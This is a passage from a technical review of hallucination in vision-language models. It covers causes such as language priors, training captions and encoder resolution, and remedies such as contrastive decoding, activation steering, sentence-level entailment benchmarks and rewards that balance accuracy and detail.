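These descriptions often included very specific details, such as car number plates and expiry dates. The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image without supplying any images, 200 times for each kind. It named diseases far more often than it called the image normal, and its common answers included heart attack and melanoma. Habits learned from text therefore needn't favour the most ordinary case. Text about medical images may mention disease more often than health.

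Text alone was also enough to answer many benchmark questions. Without the images, four leading models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on six benchmarks. The researchers then trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat all the leading vision-language models and outperformed radiologists by more than 10% on average. It must have relied on patterns in the questions and answer options.

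GPT-5.1 scored lower on three benchmarks when it was told that the image was missing and asked to guess. Asadi and colleagues infer that a model works differently when the prompt implies that an image exists, but they acknowledge that they have not identified the internal mechanism. *Mirage Probes* follows up by testing whether a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, can be used to detect answers that treat a missing image as present.

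Removing the image is an intervention, but it doesn't show how much language habits contribute when the image is present.

### Training text that says more than the image shows

A model could acquire these habits by training on descriptions that mention things it cannot detect. LLaVA's developers had GPT-4 write such descriptions from the captions, object labels and object positions for COCO photos, without the photos themselves. *HallE-Control* (Zhai, Yang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 had added no objects of its own, but that some of the labelled objects were so small, blurred or hidden that even people struggled to find them.

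Suppose a training description correctly mentions a remote control on a sofa, but the remote is only a few pixels wide. The encoder passes on no usable information about it, but training still raises the probability of "remote control". The model can only learn to predict the phrase from the words around it, so it may later put remotes on other sofas. If a sofa is visibly bare, this would be a conflicting claim. Human captions that contain guesses, like the boss and employee in Flickr30K, would teach over-specific claims in the same way.

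Zhai and colleagues first varied the amount of training text. The share of LLaVA's descriptions that contained an invented object was 72% with 80,000 training examples, 82% with 158,000 and 87% with 2.4 million. But the model trained on 2.4 million examples wrote descriptions about three times as long as the model trained on 80,000, and the share of its object mentions that were invented (23%) was slightly lower than with 158,000 examples (25%). Longer descriptions may therefore explain much of the increase.

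Their next experiment changed what the training text mentioned. An object-recognition program sorted the labelled objects into those it could detect and those it missed. The researchers then prepared one set of descriptions that mentioned only detected objects and another that also included the missed ones. They used both sets to train a single added layer that changes the model's output vector e, from which it predicts the next word:

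e′ = e + εWe.

W is a matrix of learned weights. The setting ε was −1 during training on the first set and +1 on the second, and a user can choose any value in between. For the larger of two LLaVA models, moving ε from +1 to −1 cut the share of invented object mentions from 14.6% to 6.4%. The descriptions also grew from 102 to 136 words and named slightly more objects, so the improvement did not come from describing less. For the smaller model, the share fell from 26.6% to 20.9%.

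The test used only 100 photos, but it directly changed the suspected cause. In a related experiment, the training text had brackets around the missed objects, and the model learned to add brackets itself. In the smaller model's new descriptions, 64% of the bracketed objects were invented, compared with 17% of the others. The model therefore has some internal information about which objects it is guessing.

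Cropping the training images can create the same mismatch, so Yu and colleagues stopped cropping them for RLHF-V. Their comparison of training with and without cropping was also an intervention, but the two versions differed by only six of 146 answers.

### Detail too fine for the image encoder

If the encoder loses small details, sharper input should reduce invention. Zhai and colleagues tested this on a version of LLaVA at three resolutions:

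| Input resolution | Descriptions with an invented object | Object mentions that were invented | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 × 112 | 79% | 21.7% | 110 |
| 224 × 224 | 74% | 19.3% | 113 |
| 336 × 336 | 64% | 16.0% | 109 |

Description length hardly changed, so it can't explain the result. The comparison between 112 and 224 pixels is the better controlled one because both settings used the same encoder. For the lower setting, the researchers shrank each picture and then enlarged it again, which removed detail but kept the input the same size. A larger language model helped less consistently. The share of LLaVA descriptions with an invented object was 82% with both 7 billion and 33 billion parameters.

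An encoder can also give two visibly different pictures nearly the same vector. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Hallucinations of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, searched COCO for pairs of photos that had nearly the same vector in CLIP, the encoder in many open models, but very different vectors in another encoder. They wrote 800 questions about these photos, and GPT-4V got 204 wrong. It missed 72 of the 100 questions about which way an object faced but none of the 100 about shape. This is weaker evidence than the resolution experiment because the researchers didn't change the encoder to see whether the errors went away, and GPT-4V may not use CLIP.

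Detail lost in the image encoder should mainly lead to conflicting claims. If the encoder blurs a sign and the model guesses its wording, a person who looks at the full photo can usually tell whether the guess is right. Higher resolution wouldn't help with an over-specific claim, such as that a dog is a rescue, because the photo doesn't show where the dog came from.

### Attention to the model's own words

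When a model computes its next token, each of its layers uses a mechanism called attention to give every earlier token a weight, and tokens with larger weights contribute more information. The image patches, the question and the model's own words share a total weight of 1, so as a description grows, the model's own words may take a larger share and leave less for the image. Language habits would then have more influence, which could produce both conflicting and over-specific claims.

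Jana and colleagues grouped about 3,000 object words from LLaVA-1.5's descriptions by how strongly the model attended to the image when it wrote them. About 28% of the words in the lowest-attention group named objects that were not in the image, compared with 9% to 12% in the higher-attention groups.

In *PAS*, Hoang-Xuan and colleagues propose a detector called the Prelim Attention Score. For each object word, it adds up the model's attention weights on the text already generated in that description, normally using only the first layer. A high total suggests that the object is not in the image. The detector's average AUROC was 85%, compared with 80% for a similar detector based on attention to the image, and it needs no extra runs of the model. Clark (2026), in *Seeing Or Guessing?*, describes it as a monitor that can run alongside a model. An outside user could not apply it to a commercial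 model whose attention weights are private.

The score works better as a detector than as an explanation. In LLaVA's first layer, attention to the model's own words gave an AUROC of 84.2%, but attention to the image gave 84.1%, to the question 83.9%, and to the marker that begins the input 83.1%. Because the attention weights add up to 1, when one rises, others fall, so these figures can't show which one matters. Total attention to the model's own words also tends to grow as it writes more, and errors are more common late in long descriptions, so part of the score's success may reflect a word's position. The tests covered only whether objects existed, not their attributes or relations.

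*Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) found that real and invented objects received about the same amount of attention in layers 20 to 27 of LLaVA-1.5, where attention to the image is strongest. This challenges the idea that hallucination comes from too little attention to the image. It doesn't strictly contradict the other results, which used different layers or a different measure of attention.

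The researchers then masked the image patches that had received the most attention when the model mentioned an object that wasn't there, and had the model describe the picture again. In about two-thirds of cases, the new description left the object out, which suggests that the error came from unclear visual evidence. For example, the model had apparently based a "bowl" on a round, ceramic-looking area. In the other third, the model still mentioned the object, such as a microwave in a kitchen that had none, and its attention moved to another part of the picture. This suggests that the error came from language habits.

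This intervention suggests that both causes matter in the same model. The exact split between them is less certain, because any change to a picture can alter the wording of a new description. Some of the inventions might also have disappeared if the researchers had masked random patches.

### Prompts that contain the error

Sometimes the false detail comes from the user. Wang and colleagues collected 7,748 questions for *HaloQuest* in three categories, two of which closely match conflicting and over-specific claims. False-premise questions assume something that the image contradicts. If a question asks whether a man's earring is gold or silver when he isn't wearing one, a model that answers "gold" makes a conflicting claim. Questions with insufficient context ask for something the image can't settle, such as the name of an unidentifiable city, and naming one would be over-specific. The third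 category covers subtle but visible details. Every open model tested answered fewer than 36% of the questions correctly.

That result shows models fail on such questions, but the false premise may not be the only cause, because the questions are hard in several ways. *FINER*, a later benchmark, isolates the false detail better by pairing true and false versions of a question. For the dog photo, the false version might be "Can you see a black dog on a grey sofa in this image?" The model chooses between "yes" and four answers of the form "No, but I can see…", only one of which is correct. Most of *HaloQuest*'s false premises concern absent objects, whereas *FINER* can change a single attribute or relation of an object that is in the image. None of the five answers allows for a detail that can't be confirmed or ruled out from the image, so *FINER* tests only for conflicting claims.

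Correct background information can also cause hallucinations. Monk (2026), in *What a model sees with nothing to go on*, used the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B to describe 5,228 objects from an Egyptian museum in Turin. An earlier version of the software had given the model each object's title. When the title was *Medal to Commemorate the Treaty of Versailles*, the model reported those words as an inscription on the medal. Removing the titles fixed the problem, which is evidence from an intervention, but Monk reports only one example and no error rate.

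The instructions also required the model to flag visible lettering that it couldn't read reliably. It never did so in a sample of 100 Egyptian objects, which Monk takes as a sign that this part of the system was broken. The software Monk built for museum staff hides the catalogue record by default, because reviewers who read the title first may be more likely to accept a description that agrees with it.

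### Contrastive decoding

If language habits cause an error, the model should still favour the wrong word when the picture is too distorted to be useful. Contrastive decoding uses this to correct the model as it writes. The software runs the model twice for each token, once with the original picture and once with a distorted copy, and combines the logits:

new logit = (1 + α) × logit with the original − α × logit with the distorted copy.

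α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the model has written "beside the dog is a", and "cat" has a logit of 5.0 with the original picture and 4.9 with the copy, while "lamp" has 4.8 and 3.0. The model would normally favour "cat". Setting α = 1 doubles the original logit and subtracts the copy's, so "cat" gets 10.0 − 4.9 = 5.1, "lamp" gets 9.6 − 3.0 = 6.6, and the model favours "lamp" instead. Another rule excludes tokens that were very unlikely with the original picture, since the subtraction could otherwise promote an absurd word.

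The method should help less with over-specific claims. Once the model has begun to state the dog's age, "two", "three" and "four" probably have similar logits with both pictures, so the subtraction barely changes their order.

Recent results are mixed. Jana and colleagues found that contrastive decoding lowered the share of LLaVA-1.5 descriptions with an invented object from 56.6% to 49.2% when the model sampled tokens at random. In *Same Attention, Different Truths*, with somewhat different sampling settings, the share fell only from 59.0% to 56.3%. Choosing the most likely token each time gave 49.8%. A variant that compares the original picture with no picture raised the share from 47.8% to 56.8% in one of Jana and colleagues' tests. Another method, which also strengthens attention to the image, added a giraffe statue and a boat to a description of people flying kites.

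Chen, Zhang and colleagues argue in *VCGD* (2026) that contrastive decoding cannot supply information the model failed to perceive. In their alternative, a second model writes short statements about the picture. The method then blends the main model's predictions from the picture with its predictions from those statements, giving the statements less weight when they match the picture poorly. This could help with details the main model misses, but it also introduces the second model's mistakes.

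### Steering internal activations

The method that Jana and colleagues propose acts on attention. At each token and in selected layers, the software calculates h, the average strength of attention to the image before the model converts it into weights. If h is above a threshold τ, nothing changes. If it is lower, the software adds a small vector θ to the model's internal activations. Because h depends linearly on these activations, adding θ raises h by g · θ, where g is the gradient of h (how much h changes with each activation). The smallest vector that raises h to the threshold is

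θ = (τ − h) × g / |g|².

For example, if h is 0.5 too low and g = (3, 4), then |g|² = 25 and θ = (0.06, 0.08). Adding θ raises h by 3 × 0.06 + 4 × 0.08 = 0.5. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same and needs no training.

With random sampling, steering reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5 descriptions with an invented object from 56.6% to 47.2%, and the share of real objects mentioned rose from 73.1% to 74.9%. The result was only two points better than contrastive decoding in the same test, but steering keeps about 80% of the model's normal speed because it avoids the second run. It also provides some causal evidence for the attention explanation, since strengthening attention to the image reduced hallucination, but this isn't conclusive because the added vector also changes other information in the activations.

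*Same Attention, Different Truths* uses a different remedy for each of the two causes found in its masking experiment. The method first applies the model's output layer directly to the most attended image patches to see which word they would produce. If that word doesn't match the object in the description, the method masks those patches and generates the description again. If the new description still mentions the object, the method adds the logits from the most attended patch to the model's prediction, which favours words that the image supports. This reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5 descriptions with an invented object from 49.8% to 26.8%. On AMBER, invented mentions fell from 6.9% to 2.8%, while coverage of real objects stayed at about 51%, so the improvement did not come from leaving real objects out.

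## 2024 to 2025: verdicts on each sentence, and automatic raters

Researchers tested most of these methods by counting invented objects, which can't show whether a model makes fewer over-specific claims. To measure over-specific claims, raters need a way to record that the image neither supports nor contradicts a claim. Visual entailment has a "neutral" label for this, and by 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind were using visual entailment labels to rate long descriptions.

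### Counting sentences that the image doesn't support

Steiner, Susano Pinto and colleagues (2024) presented a family of open vision-language models in *PaliGemma 2*. They trained some of the models on *DOCCI* to write long descriptions. DOCCI contains about 15,000 photos, all taken by one researcher, with human-written descriptions that average 136 words. These models and several other captioners then described 100 DOCCI photos.

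Five raters judged every sentence. They saw the photo and the whole description with one sentence highlighted, and chose one of four labels for how the sentence relates to the image. If the description of the dog on the sofa had five short sentences, the labels would probably be:

| Sentence | Label |
|---|---|
| A brown dog sleeps on a grey sofa. | Entailment |
| A cat sits beside it. | Contradiction |
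| The dog is a three-year-old rescue. | Neutral |
| It is late afternoon. | Neutral |
| The room feels peaceful. | Nothing to assess, or neutral |

Raters using this form can mark "three-year-old rescue" as "neutral" instead of right or wrong. But Steiner and colleagues merged "neutral" and "contradiction" into one category, non-entailment, and reported only the percentage of each captioner's sentences that fell into it.

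| Captioner | Average length in characters | Sentences | Non-entailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 484 | 5.6 | 52.3% |
| InstructBLIP | 510 | 4.0 | 42.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 395 | 4.2 | 40.6% |
| VILA | 871 | 8.6 | 28.6% |
| PaliGemma 2, 3B | 529 | 7.7 | 28.4% |
| PaliGemma 2, 10B | 521 | 7.5 | 20.3% |

The comparison favours PaliGemma 2 in two ways. Steiner and colleagues used ratings on these 100 photos to choose their best models, retrained those on more data, and then tested them on the same photos. PaliGemma 2 also writes shorter sentences, averaging about 69 characters for the 10B model against 101 for VILA. Longer sentences contain more claims, and one bad claim makes the whole sentence non-entailed. Per 1,000 characters, the two models wrote almost the same number of non-entailed sentences (2.9 for PaliGemma 2 and 2.8 for VILA).

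### DOCCI-Critique

Gordon, Bitton and colleagues (2025), in *Unblocking Fine-Grained Evaluation of Detailed Captions*, turned this procedure into a public benchmark called DOCCI-Critique. It contains 14 captioners' descriptions of the same 100 photos, for a total of 1,400 descriptions and 10,216 sentences. Five online workers, paid $20 an hour, judged each sentence and wrote a reason whenever they chose "neutral" or "contradiction". Six captioners appear in both this study and the earlier one. Five of them have the same error rate in both studies, so Gordon and colleagues probably reused the earlier ratings. The sixth, VILA, has a rate of 21.1% in the benchmark and 28.6% in the earlier study.

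The share of correct sentences in a description ranged from 45.6% for MiniGPT-4 to 97.1% for GPT-4o. The newest captioners in the benchmark date from 2024, so these figures don't cover later models.

| Captioner | Sentences per description | Correct sentences | Descriptions with no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 5.6 | 45.6% | 4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 4.2 | 60.0% | 19% |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 2.0 | 80.4% | 71% |
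| Qwen2-VL | 9.8 | 87.6% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 12.0 | 95.1% | 64% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 11.8 | 96.1% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 6.2 | 97.1% | 83% |

The share of error-free descriptions, in the last column, depends heavily on length. Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o differ by only one point per sentence but by 15 points per description. If errors were independent, 63% of Gemini 1.5 Flash's descriptions would be error-free (0.961^11.8), compared with 83% of GPT-4o's (0.971^6.2), so most of the gap comes from Gemini 1.5 Flash's longer descriptions. mPLUG-Owl3 beat both Gemini models on this measure by writing only two sentences.

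The raters' written reasons show what they were reacting to. One captioner described eight flamingos in a row. One rater saw at least ten and others counted eleven, but they agreed that the sentence was wrong. The next sentence mentioned trees in the background, and a rater objected that there was only blurry foliage or land, which comes close to saying that the photo doesn't show whether there are trees.

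Raters also recorded whether each sentence makes any claim about the image. A sentence about what flamingos eat drew no written objections, so apparently nobody counted it as an error. It would generally count as a hallucination under Mickus and colleagues' rules. Gordon and colleagues did not use the answers about image claims in their results, but they suggest sending general statements like this one to a separate fact-checker.

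### What happened to "neutral"

The rating form in the appendix has buttons for "Nothing to assess", "Contradiction", "Neutral" and "Entailment", but doesn't define them. In the main text, Gordon and colleagues explain "neutral" as "not verifiable/contradicted", which overlaps with the definition of contradiction. A rater could reasonably have chosen "neutral" for an over-specific claim, a partly wrong sentence or one they were unsure about.

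In the form's own example, a captioner wrote that a toy pig has black hooves on its front and back feet and a pink nose. The rater chose "contradiction" and explained that the back hooves are pink and the front hooves are not visible. The claim about the back hooves conflicts with the image, and the claim about the front hooves is over-specific if they are hidden. The sentence gets only one label, so the over-specific claim is not counted, even before anyone merges the categories.

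When contradictions and unsupported guesses are merged into one non-entailment rate, a captioner that describes cats that aren't in the image can get the same score as one that guesses the ages of dogs that are. If a new training method halves the rate, the rate won't show whether the model contradicts the image less often or speculates about it less often.

There are good reasons to merge the labels anyway. Bowman and colleagues found in 2015 that people agreed least about "neutral", and the merged category doesn't depend on where raters draw the line between "can't tell" and "false". Merging also makes it easier to reach a majority. If two raters choose "entailment", two choose "neutral" and one chooses "contradiction", no label has a majority until the last two are merged into non-entailment, which then has three of the five votes. Steiner and colleagues report that all the raters agreed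 about entailment in 84% of cases, without correcting for chance. They don't report how well raters agreed when choosing between "neutral" and "contradiction", so the quality of the separate labels is unknown. They could still have published the split with a warning about its reliability.

*Bridging the Visual Gap* (2024) treats neutral claims differently. Its method, DNLI, uses a language model to divide a description into single claims. The automatic version discards any claim labelled neutral, because such claims may be matters of taste or visible details that the human-written caption doesn't mention. This is sensible when the evidence is a caption, but DNLI's automatic score would therefore ignore "three-year-old", which DOCCI-Critique would count as an error.

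### VNLI-Critique

Five human judgments per sentence are expensive, so Gordon and colleagues trained a detector, VNLI-Critique, to replace them. It is a version of the 10B PaliGemma 2 model, and training it took about an hour and a half and cost roughly $230 in computing.

To get a wide range of errors to learn from, Gordon and colleagues generated descriptions with more than 70 variants of PaliGemma 2, each trained on DOCCI with different settings. People rated the sentences with the same form. The majority verdict became the label, and the longest written reason became the reference explanation of the error. The longest reason isn't always the best, and they suggest combining several in future.

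The paper describes this training set as distinct from DOCCI-Critique, but its discussion of limitations refers to the detector as trained on DOCCI-Critique. If the detector did train on the benchmark, its benchmark scores are too high. Even if it didn't, it had the advantage of learning from the same rating procedure.

The detector receives the image, the sentence and the part of the description that comes before it. Without the earlier text, "It is wearing a red collar" could refer to the dog or the cat. The prompt asks whether the sentence aligns with the image, and the answer must be "Yes" or "No". The detector's confidence in each answer then gives a score between 0 and 1:

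score = exp(c_yes) / (exp(c_yes) + exp(c_no)).

If c_yes is 2 and c_no is 1, the score is 0.73. The sentence passes if "Yes" has the higher confidence. "No" covers both neutral and contradicted sentences, because the detector's training labels combined the two.

A second prompt says that the sentence is inaccurate and asks the model for an explanation, called a critique. In one example, the sentence described a woman holding a yellow umbrella, and the critique said that she is holding a yellow fan. Because the prompt says the sentence is inaccurate, the model has to find fault even with a correct sentence that it flagged by mistake.

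### Ranking captioners is easier than judging sentences

Gordon and colleagues tested the detector on two tasks. The first was to rank the 14 captioners by accuracy, and the measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. For n captioners,

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n³ − n),

where d is the difference between a captioner's places in the two rankings. When people and VNLI-Critique ranked the captioners by their share of error-free descriptions, no captioner's place differed by more than one and a half (the half comes from a tie). The squared differences add up to 8.5, so ρ = 1 − 51/2,730 = 0.98.

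The other task was to judge single sentences. The table gives the rank correlation for the overall share of correct sentences, followed by two measures of the verdicts on individual sentences. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect sentences, so a detector can't score well by marking every sentence correct.

| Detector | Rank correlation | AUROC, single sentences | Macro-F1, single sentences |
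|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | – | 48% | – |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 0.74 | 73% | 0.65 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.86 | 76% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.98 | 73% | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o | 0.98 | – | 0.74 |
| VNLI-Critique | 0.98 | 93% | 0.83 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked the captioners about as well as VNLI-Critique did, but its AUROC on single sentences was 20 points lower. Some simple algebra shows how this can happen. Suppose a detector approves 95% of correct sentences and 60% of incorrect ones. If a share p of a captioner's sentences is correct, the detector approves

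0.95p + 0.60(1 − p) = 0.60 + 0.35p

of them. Captioners with 50%, 80% and 97% correct sentences would score 78%, 88% and 94%. The order is right, even though the detector misses most of the errors. Random mistakes also largely cancel out over the hundreds of sentences that most of the captioners wrote.

LLaVA-OneVision comes close to this case. It put the captioners in roughly the right order, but it would be nearly useless for finding errors in VILA's descriptions. In the raw scores in Gordon and colleagues' appendix, it accepted 98.3% of VILA's sentences, while people accepted 78.9%. For MiniGPT-4, it accepted 82.5% and people accepted 47.7%.

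The algebra assumes that the detector misses the same share of every captioner's errors. This assumption fails if a detector misses more of the errors made by a similar model. As a detector, LLaVA-OneVision accepted 99.5% of the sentences written by a LLaVA-OneVision captioner, which tied for first place in the detector's ranking. People accepted 81.5% of the captioner's sentences and ranked it eighth. A good average correlation can therefore hide a serious error about one captioner, possibly the one a developer most wants to evaluate.

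VNLI-Critique's scores were much closer to the human raters', but its flags are less reliable on strong captioners. It flagged 7.5% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's sentences, while people found only 4.6% to be wrong. Even if it caught every wrong sentence, the remaining 2.9 points, or 39% of its flags, would be false alarms. The same calculation gives at least 40% for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 38% for GPT-4o. Newer captioners may make the problem worse, because the share of false alarms tends to rise as errors become rarer.

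CLIPScore, a widely used measure of how well a text fits an image, did no better than guessing when used to check whether single sentences were accurate. It uses CLIP to turn the image into one vector and the sentence into another, and measures their similarity. A single vector can capture that a picture shows a racing car with a number on it, but may not capture whether the number is on the front or the side. SigLIP, a newer encoder that works in a similar way, scored 50%. *Toward Robust Hyper-Detailed Image Captioning* (2024) also reports that existing metrics are unreliable for measuring the accuracy of detailed descriptions, and that those based on CLIP miss errors about relations in particular. Gordon and colleagues did not use CLIPScore to rank captioners, so their results don't show whether it would do better at that.

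VNLI-Critique's lead shrank or disappeared on other datasets. Its closest rival in AUROC was VQAScore, which turns each sentence into a yes-or-no question, answered here by GPT-4o. VNLI-Critique led by 93% to 88% on DOCCI-Critique and by 86% to 85% on M-HalDetect, but scored lower on CHOCOLATE, a set of chart descriptions, by 73% to 84%. It was not trained specifically on charts, so some drop is unsurprising, but asking a general model a simple question may be the safer choice for unfamiliar images.

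### Critique and revision

A critique is useful only if it identifies the actual error. Gordon and colleagues had several models explain the errors in sentences that people had already marked as wrong, then had people judge the explanations.

| Source of the critique | Correct, DOCCI-Critique | Correct, M-HalDetect |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 36.0% | 48.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 64.9% | 79.9% |
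| GPT-4o | 73.1% | 78.8% |
| VNLI-Critique | 73.4% | 79.3% |

VNLI-Critique performed about as well as GPT-4o, a far more general model, and its slight lead means little. The percentages are consistent with samples of 342 and 179 sentences, and if those were the sample sizes, the two models differed by only one critique on each dataset. More than a fifth of VNLI-Critique's explanations were wrong or irrelevant, even though every sentence contained an error.

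Gordon and colleagues then used the critiques to repair descriptions. VNLI-Critique checks every sentence and critiques each one it flags. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, receives the flagged sentence and its critique, and rewrites the sentence to fix only the error. Gordon and colleagues tried this on model-written descriptions from two datasets, DetailCaps-4870 and PixelProse, and had people judge the flagged sentences before and after the rewrite.

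| Flagged sentences judged correct | DetailCaps-4870 | PixelProse |
|---|---|---|
| By people, before revision | 15% | 24% |
| By people, after revision | 61% | 75% |
| By VNLI-Critique, after revision | 64% | 61% |

The first improvement is 46 percentage points (reported in the abstract as "a 46% gain"), and it applies only to flagged sentences. People did not check the sentences the detector passed, so the study doesn't show how many errors remained in the full descriptions. After revision, 39% of the flagged sentences in DetailCaps-4870 and 25% of those in PixelProse were still wrong.

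Gordon and colleagues also call the 15% a "false positive rate". That term normally means the share of correct sentences that a detector flags, whereas the 15% is the share of flagged sentences that were correct. The two can differ widely. If a detector flags 100 sentences, 15 of them correct, in a set with 800 correct sentences, 15% of its flags are mistaken but its false positive rate is about 2%.

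Researchers still use the same general approach. The captioning method in *A Glance Is All You Need* (2026) splits a description into single claims, asks a vision-language model whether each is true or false, and has a language model rewrite the description without the rejected claims. It scores each claim by

h = −log(max(p_true − p_false, ε)),

where ε is a small positive number that keeps the logarithm defined, and it keeps the claim if h is below a threshold. At 90% "true" and 10% "false", h is 0.22. At 51% and 49%, it is 3.9. A suitable threshold would therefore reject a near-tie, such as a guess at the dog's age, which RLAIF-V's rule of taking the likelier answer would accept. It wouldn't help if the model were confident in the guess.

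Checking individual claims also shows more precisely what to change than judging a whole sentence does. *PoSh*, a later metric, serves a similar purpose. It represents descriptions as networks of objects, attributes and relations, then uses these networks to guide a language model that traces errors to specific parts of the text.

Revision can correct a detail or remove it. In one example from PixelProse, the original description of an anime character had light coming from the left and text at the top, and the revision changed these to the right and the bottom. The original also had the character resting one hand on his chin and holding his jacket with the other. The critique was that his hands are not visible, and the revised sentence describes him only as looking at the viewer.

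Removing an over-specific claim is usually the right repair. But a rewriting model can also make a sentence safer by removing correct details, and Gordon and colleagues did not measure how much correct detail their revisions removed.

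## 2023 to 2026: rewarding detail without rewarding invention

The easiest way to remove an error from a description is to remove the detail that contains it. "An animal is on some furniture" is an accurate description of the photo of the dog on the sofa, but it is nearly useless to someone who can't see the photo. A reward for accuracy alone pushes a model toward such descriptions, and the captioner that Gunjal and colleagues trained on M-HalDetect's labels became slightly more generic. A reward for detail alone pushes a model to add details, including wrong ones. When Yu and colleagues trained RLHF-V on GPT-4V's richer descriptions, it mentioned more objects and made far more mistakes. Since 2023, researchers have been building rewards and measures that count both accuracy and detail.

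### One reward for accuracy and one for content

Ben-Kish, Yanuka and colleagues (2023), in *MOCHa*, trained models that write one-sentence captions. Their reward for a caption is

r = α × r_f + (1 − α) × r_a + β × K.

The fidelity term r_f measures accuracy. A textual entailment program estimates p, the probability that the caption contradicts a human caption of the same photo, and r_f is the average of 1 − 2p over the human captions. The adequacy term r_a measures content using BERTScore, which compares the meaning of the caption's words with those of the human captions on a scale from about −1 to 1. K penalizes the model for moving too far from its original version. Ben-Kish and colleagues set α to 0.5, so fidelity and adequacy count equally.

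Suppose the human caption is "a dog sleeping on a couch". With invented but plausible numbers, and leaving out K, three captions might score as follows:

| Caption | p | r_f | r_a | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cat sleeps on a couch | 0.95 | −0.9 | 0.6 | −0.15 |
| An animal is on some furniture | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| A brown dog sleeps on a grey couch | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.80 |

If the reward measured only fidelity, the vague caption would score the same as the good one. Ben-Kish and colleagues tested this by training the captioning model BLIP with each reward term removed in turn.

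| Reward | Captions with an invented object | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| None (original BLIP) | 3.5% | 138.4 |
| Fidelity only | 2.3% | 132.9 |
| Adequacy only | 4.4% | 142.3 |
| Both | 3.1% | 139.6 |

The model trained on fidelity alone generated captions that avoided describing the subject. For a photo of a boy with an umbrella beside some livestock, it generated "That are some very nice people who are very fun to view them". The combined reward only slightly improved both measures.

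The fidelity term doesn't penalise over-specific claims, because they don't contradict the human captions. The adequacy term might penalise "three-year-old" because the human captions don't mention it. But like CIDEr, it can reward a guess that also appears in the human captions.

### Counting what is missing

BERTScore compares overall meaning, so it doesn't show which details a description leaves out. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PerturboLLaVA*, proposed a measure called HalFscore that counts them. GPT-4o breaks the model's description and a detailed human description into short statements, such as "clock, on, wall" or "mirror, is, pink". It then matches the two sets and lists the hallucinated and omitted concepts:

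precision = 1 − (hallucinated concepts) / (concepts in the model's description)

recall = 1 − (omitted concepts) / (concepts in the human description)

HalFscore = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If 2 of a model's 8 concepts are hallucinated and it omits 6 of the 12 in the human description, its precision is 75%, its recall is 50% and its HalFscore is 60%. If it instead gave only one concept, and that concept was correct, its precision would be 100% but its HalFscore would be 15%.

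Chen and colleagues' definition of precision is unclear about over-specific claims. They describe hallucinated concepts as ones that contradict the human description, but define precision as the share of concepts that match it. Some concepts do neither, such as a dog's age or a visible cushion that the human writer didn't mention. If 6 of 10 concepts match, 1 contradicts and 3 do neither, precision is 90% if only contradictions count as errors and 60% if only matches count as correct.

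Chen and colleagues used HalFscore to test a way to weaken a model's language habits. During training, they put misleading text before each question, so the model could answer correctly only by relying on the image. For example, a remark that bananas turn yellow as they ripen came before a question about a green banana. This training raised LLaVA-1.5's precision from 53.3% to 59.5% and its recall from 45.8% to 46.5%.

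With a harsher version, which didn't warn the model about the misleading text, the share of descriptions with an invented object, as measured by CHAIR, fell from 36.1% to 32.3%. But the descriptions were 12% shorter, and HalFscore fell from 52.2 to 52.0 because the loss of recall outweighed a small gain in precision. The correlation with human ratings was 0.81 for precision and 0.78 for recall, though the test covered only four models.

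### Longer is not the same as more specific

A model can also seem detailed just by using more words. *When More Words Say Less* (Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss, 2026) defines a description as more specific if it is true of fewer possible images. "Small red chair" is more specific than "red chair" because every image that fits the first phrase also fits the second, but not the reverse. This kind of specificity is desirable, unlike over-specificity.

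The researchers measured specificity with 5,000 COCO photos. For each description, they used CLIP to score how well the text matched every photo, then noted where the photo it described ranked. A rank of 1 means that no other photo matched better. They also used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite human captions in two ways. The verbose version said the same thing in more words, for example by changing "three girls" to "a total of three girls". The composite version combined the details from all five human captions of the photo.

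| Description | Average rank of the right photo |
|---|---|
| Written by GPT-4o-mini from the photo | 7.9 |
| Composite | 12.2 |
| One human caption | 26.8 |
| Verbose | 34.2 |

To test whether people care about specificity, Kapur and colleagues showed 30 participants 30 photos each, with two descriptions per photo. The participants chose the description they would want if they couldn't see the photo. They preferred composite descriptions to the original captions and to verbose descriptions of similar length. But the instructions told them to take into account that some long descriptions contain less information than shorter ones, which may have pushed them towards that result. They could also see the photos, so they had to imagine what a blind reader would want.

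How a user asks for a short description also matters. When Kapur and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to be as concise as possible, its descriptions became shorter and slightly more specific. The right photo ranked about ten places lower with a strict 200-character limit than with the request for concision, even after they accounted for length.

Specificity can't replace a check on accuracy. A description is more specific when it is true of fewer images, so "three-year-old dog" is more specific than "dog" even if nobody could tell the dog's age from the photo. False details can also help a description stand out, although CLIP usually penalised them in one test. When the researchers changed one detail in each of 37 correct descriptions, the right photo's average rank worsened from 17 to 31. They warn that an unusual false detail could still go unpenalised.

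*SPECS* (2025) retrains CLIP to raise its score when a description gains a correct detail and lower it when the description gains a wrong one. The retrained model did so for 95% of correct details and 90% of wrong ones, compared with 63% and 68% for ordinary CLIP. However, the wrong details came at random from descriptions of other photos, so they are much easier to reject than a plausible mistake, such as mentioning a cat beside a dog when the photo shows only the dog.

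### Where long descriptions go wrong

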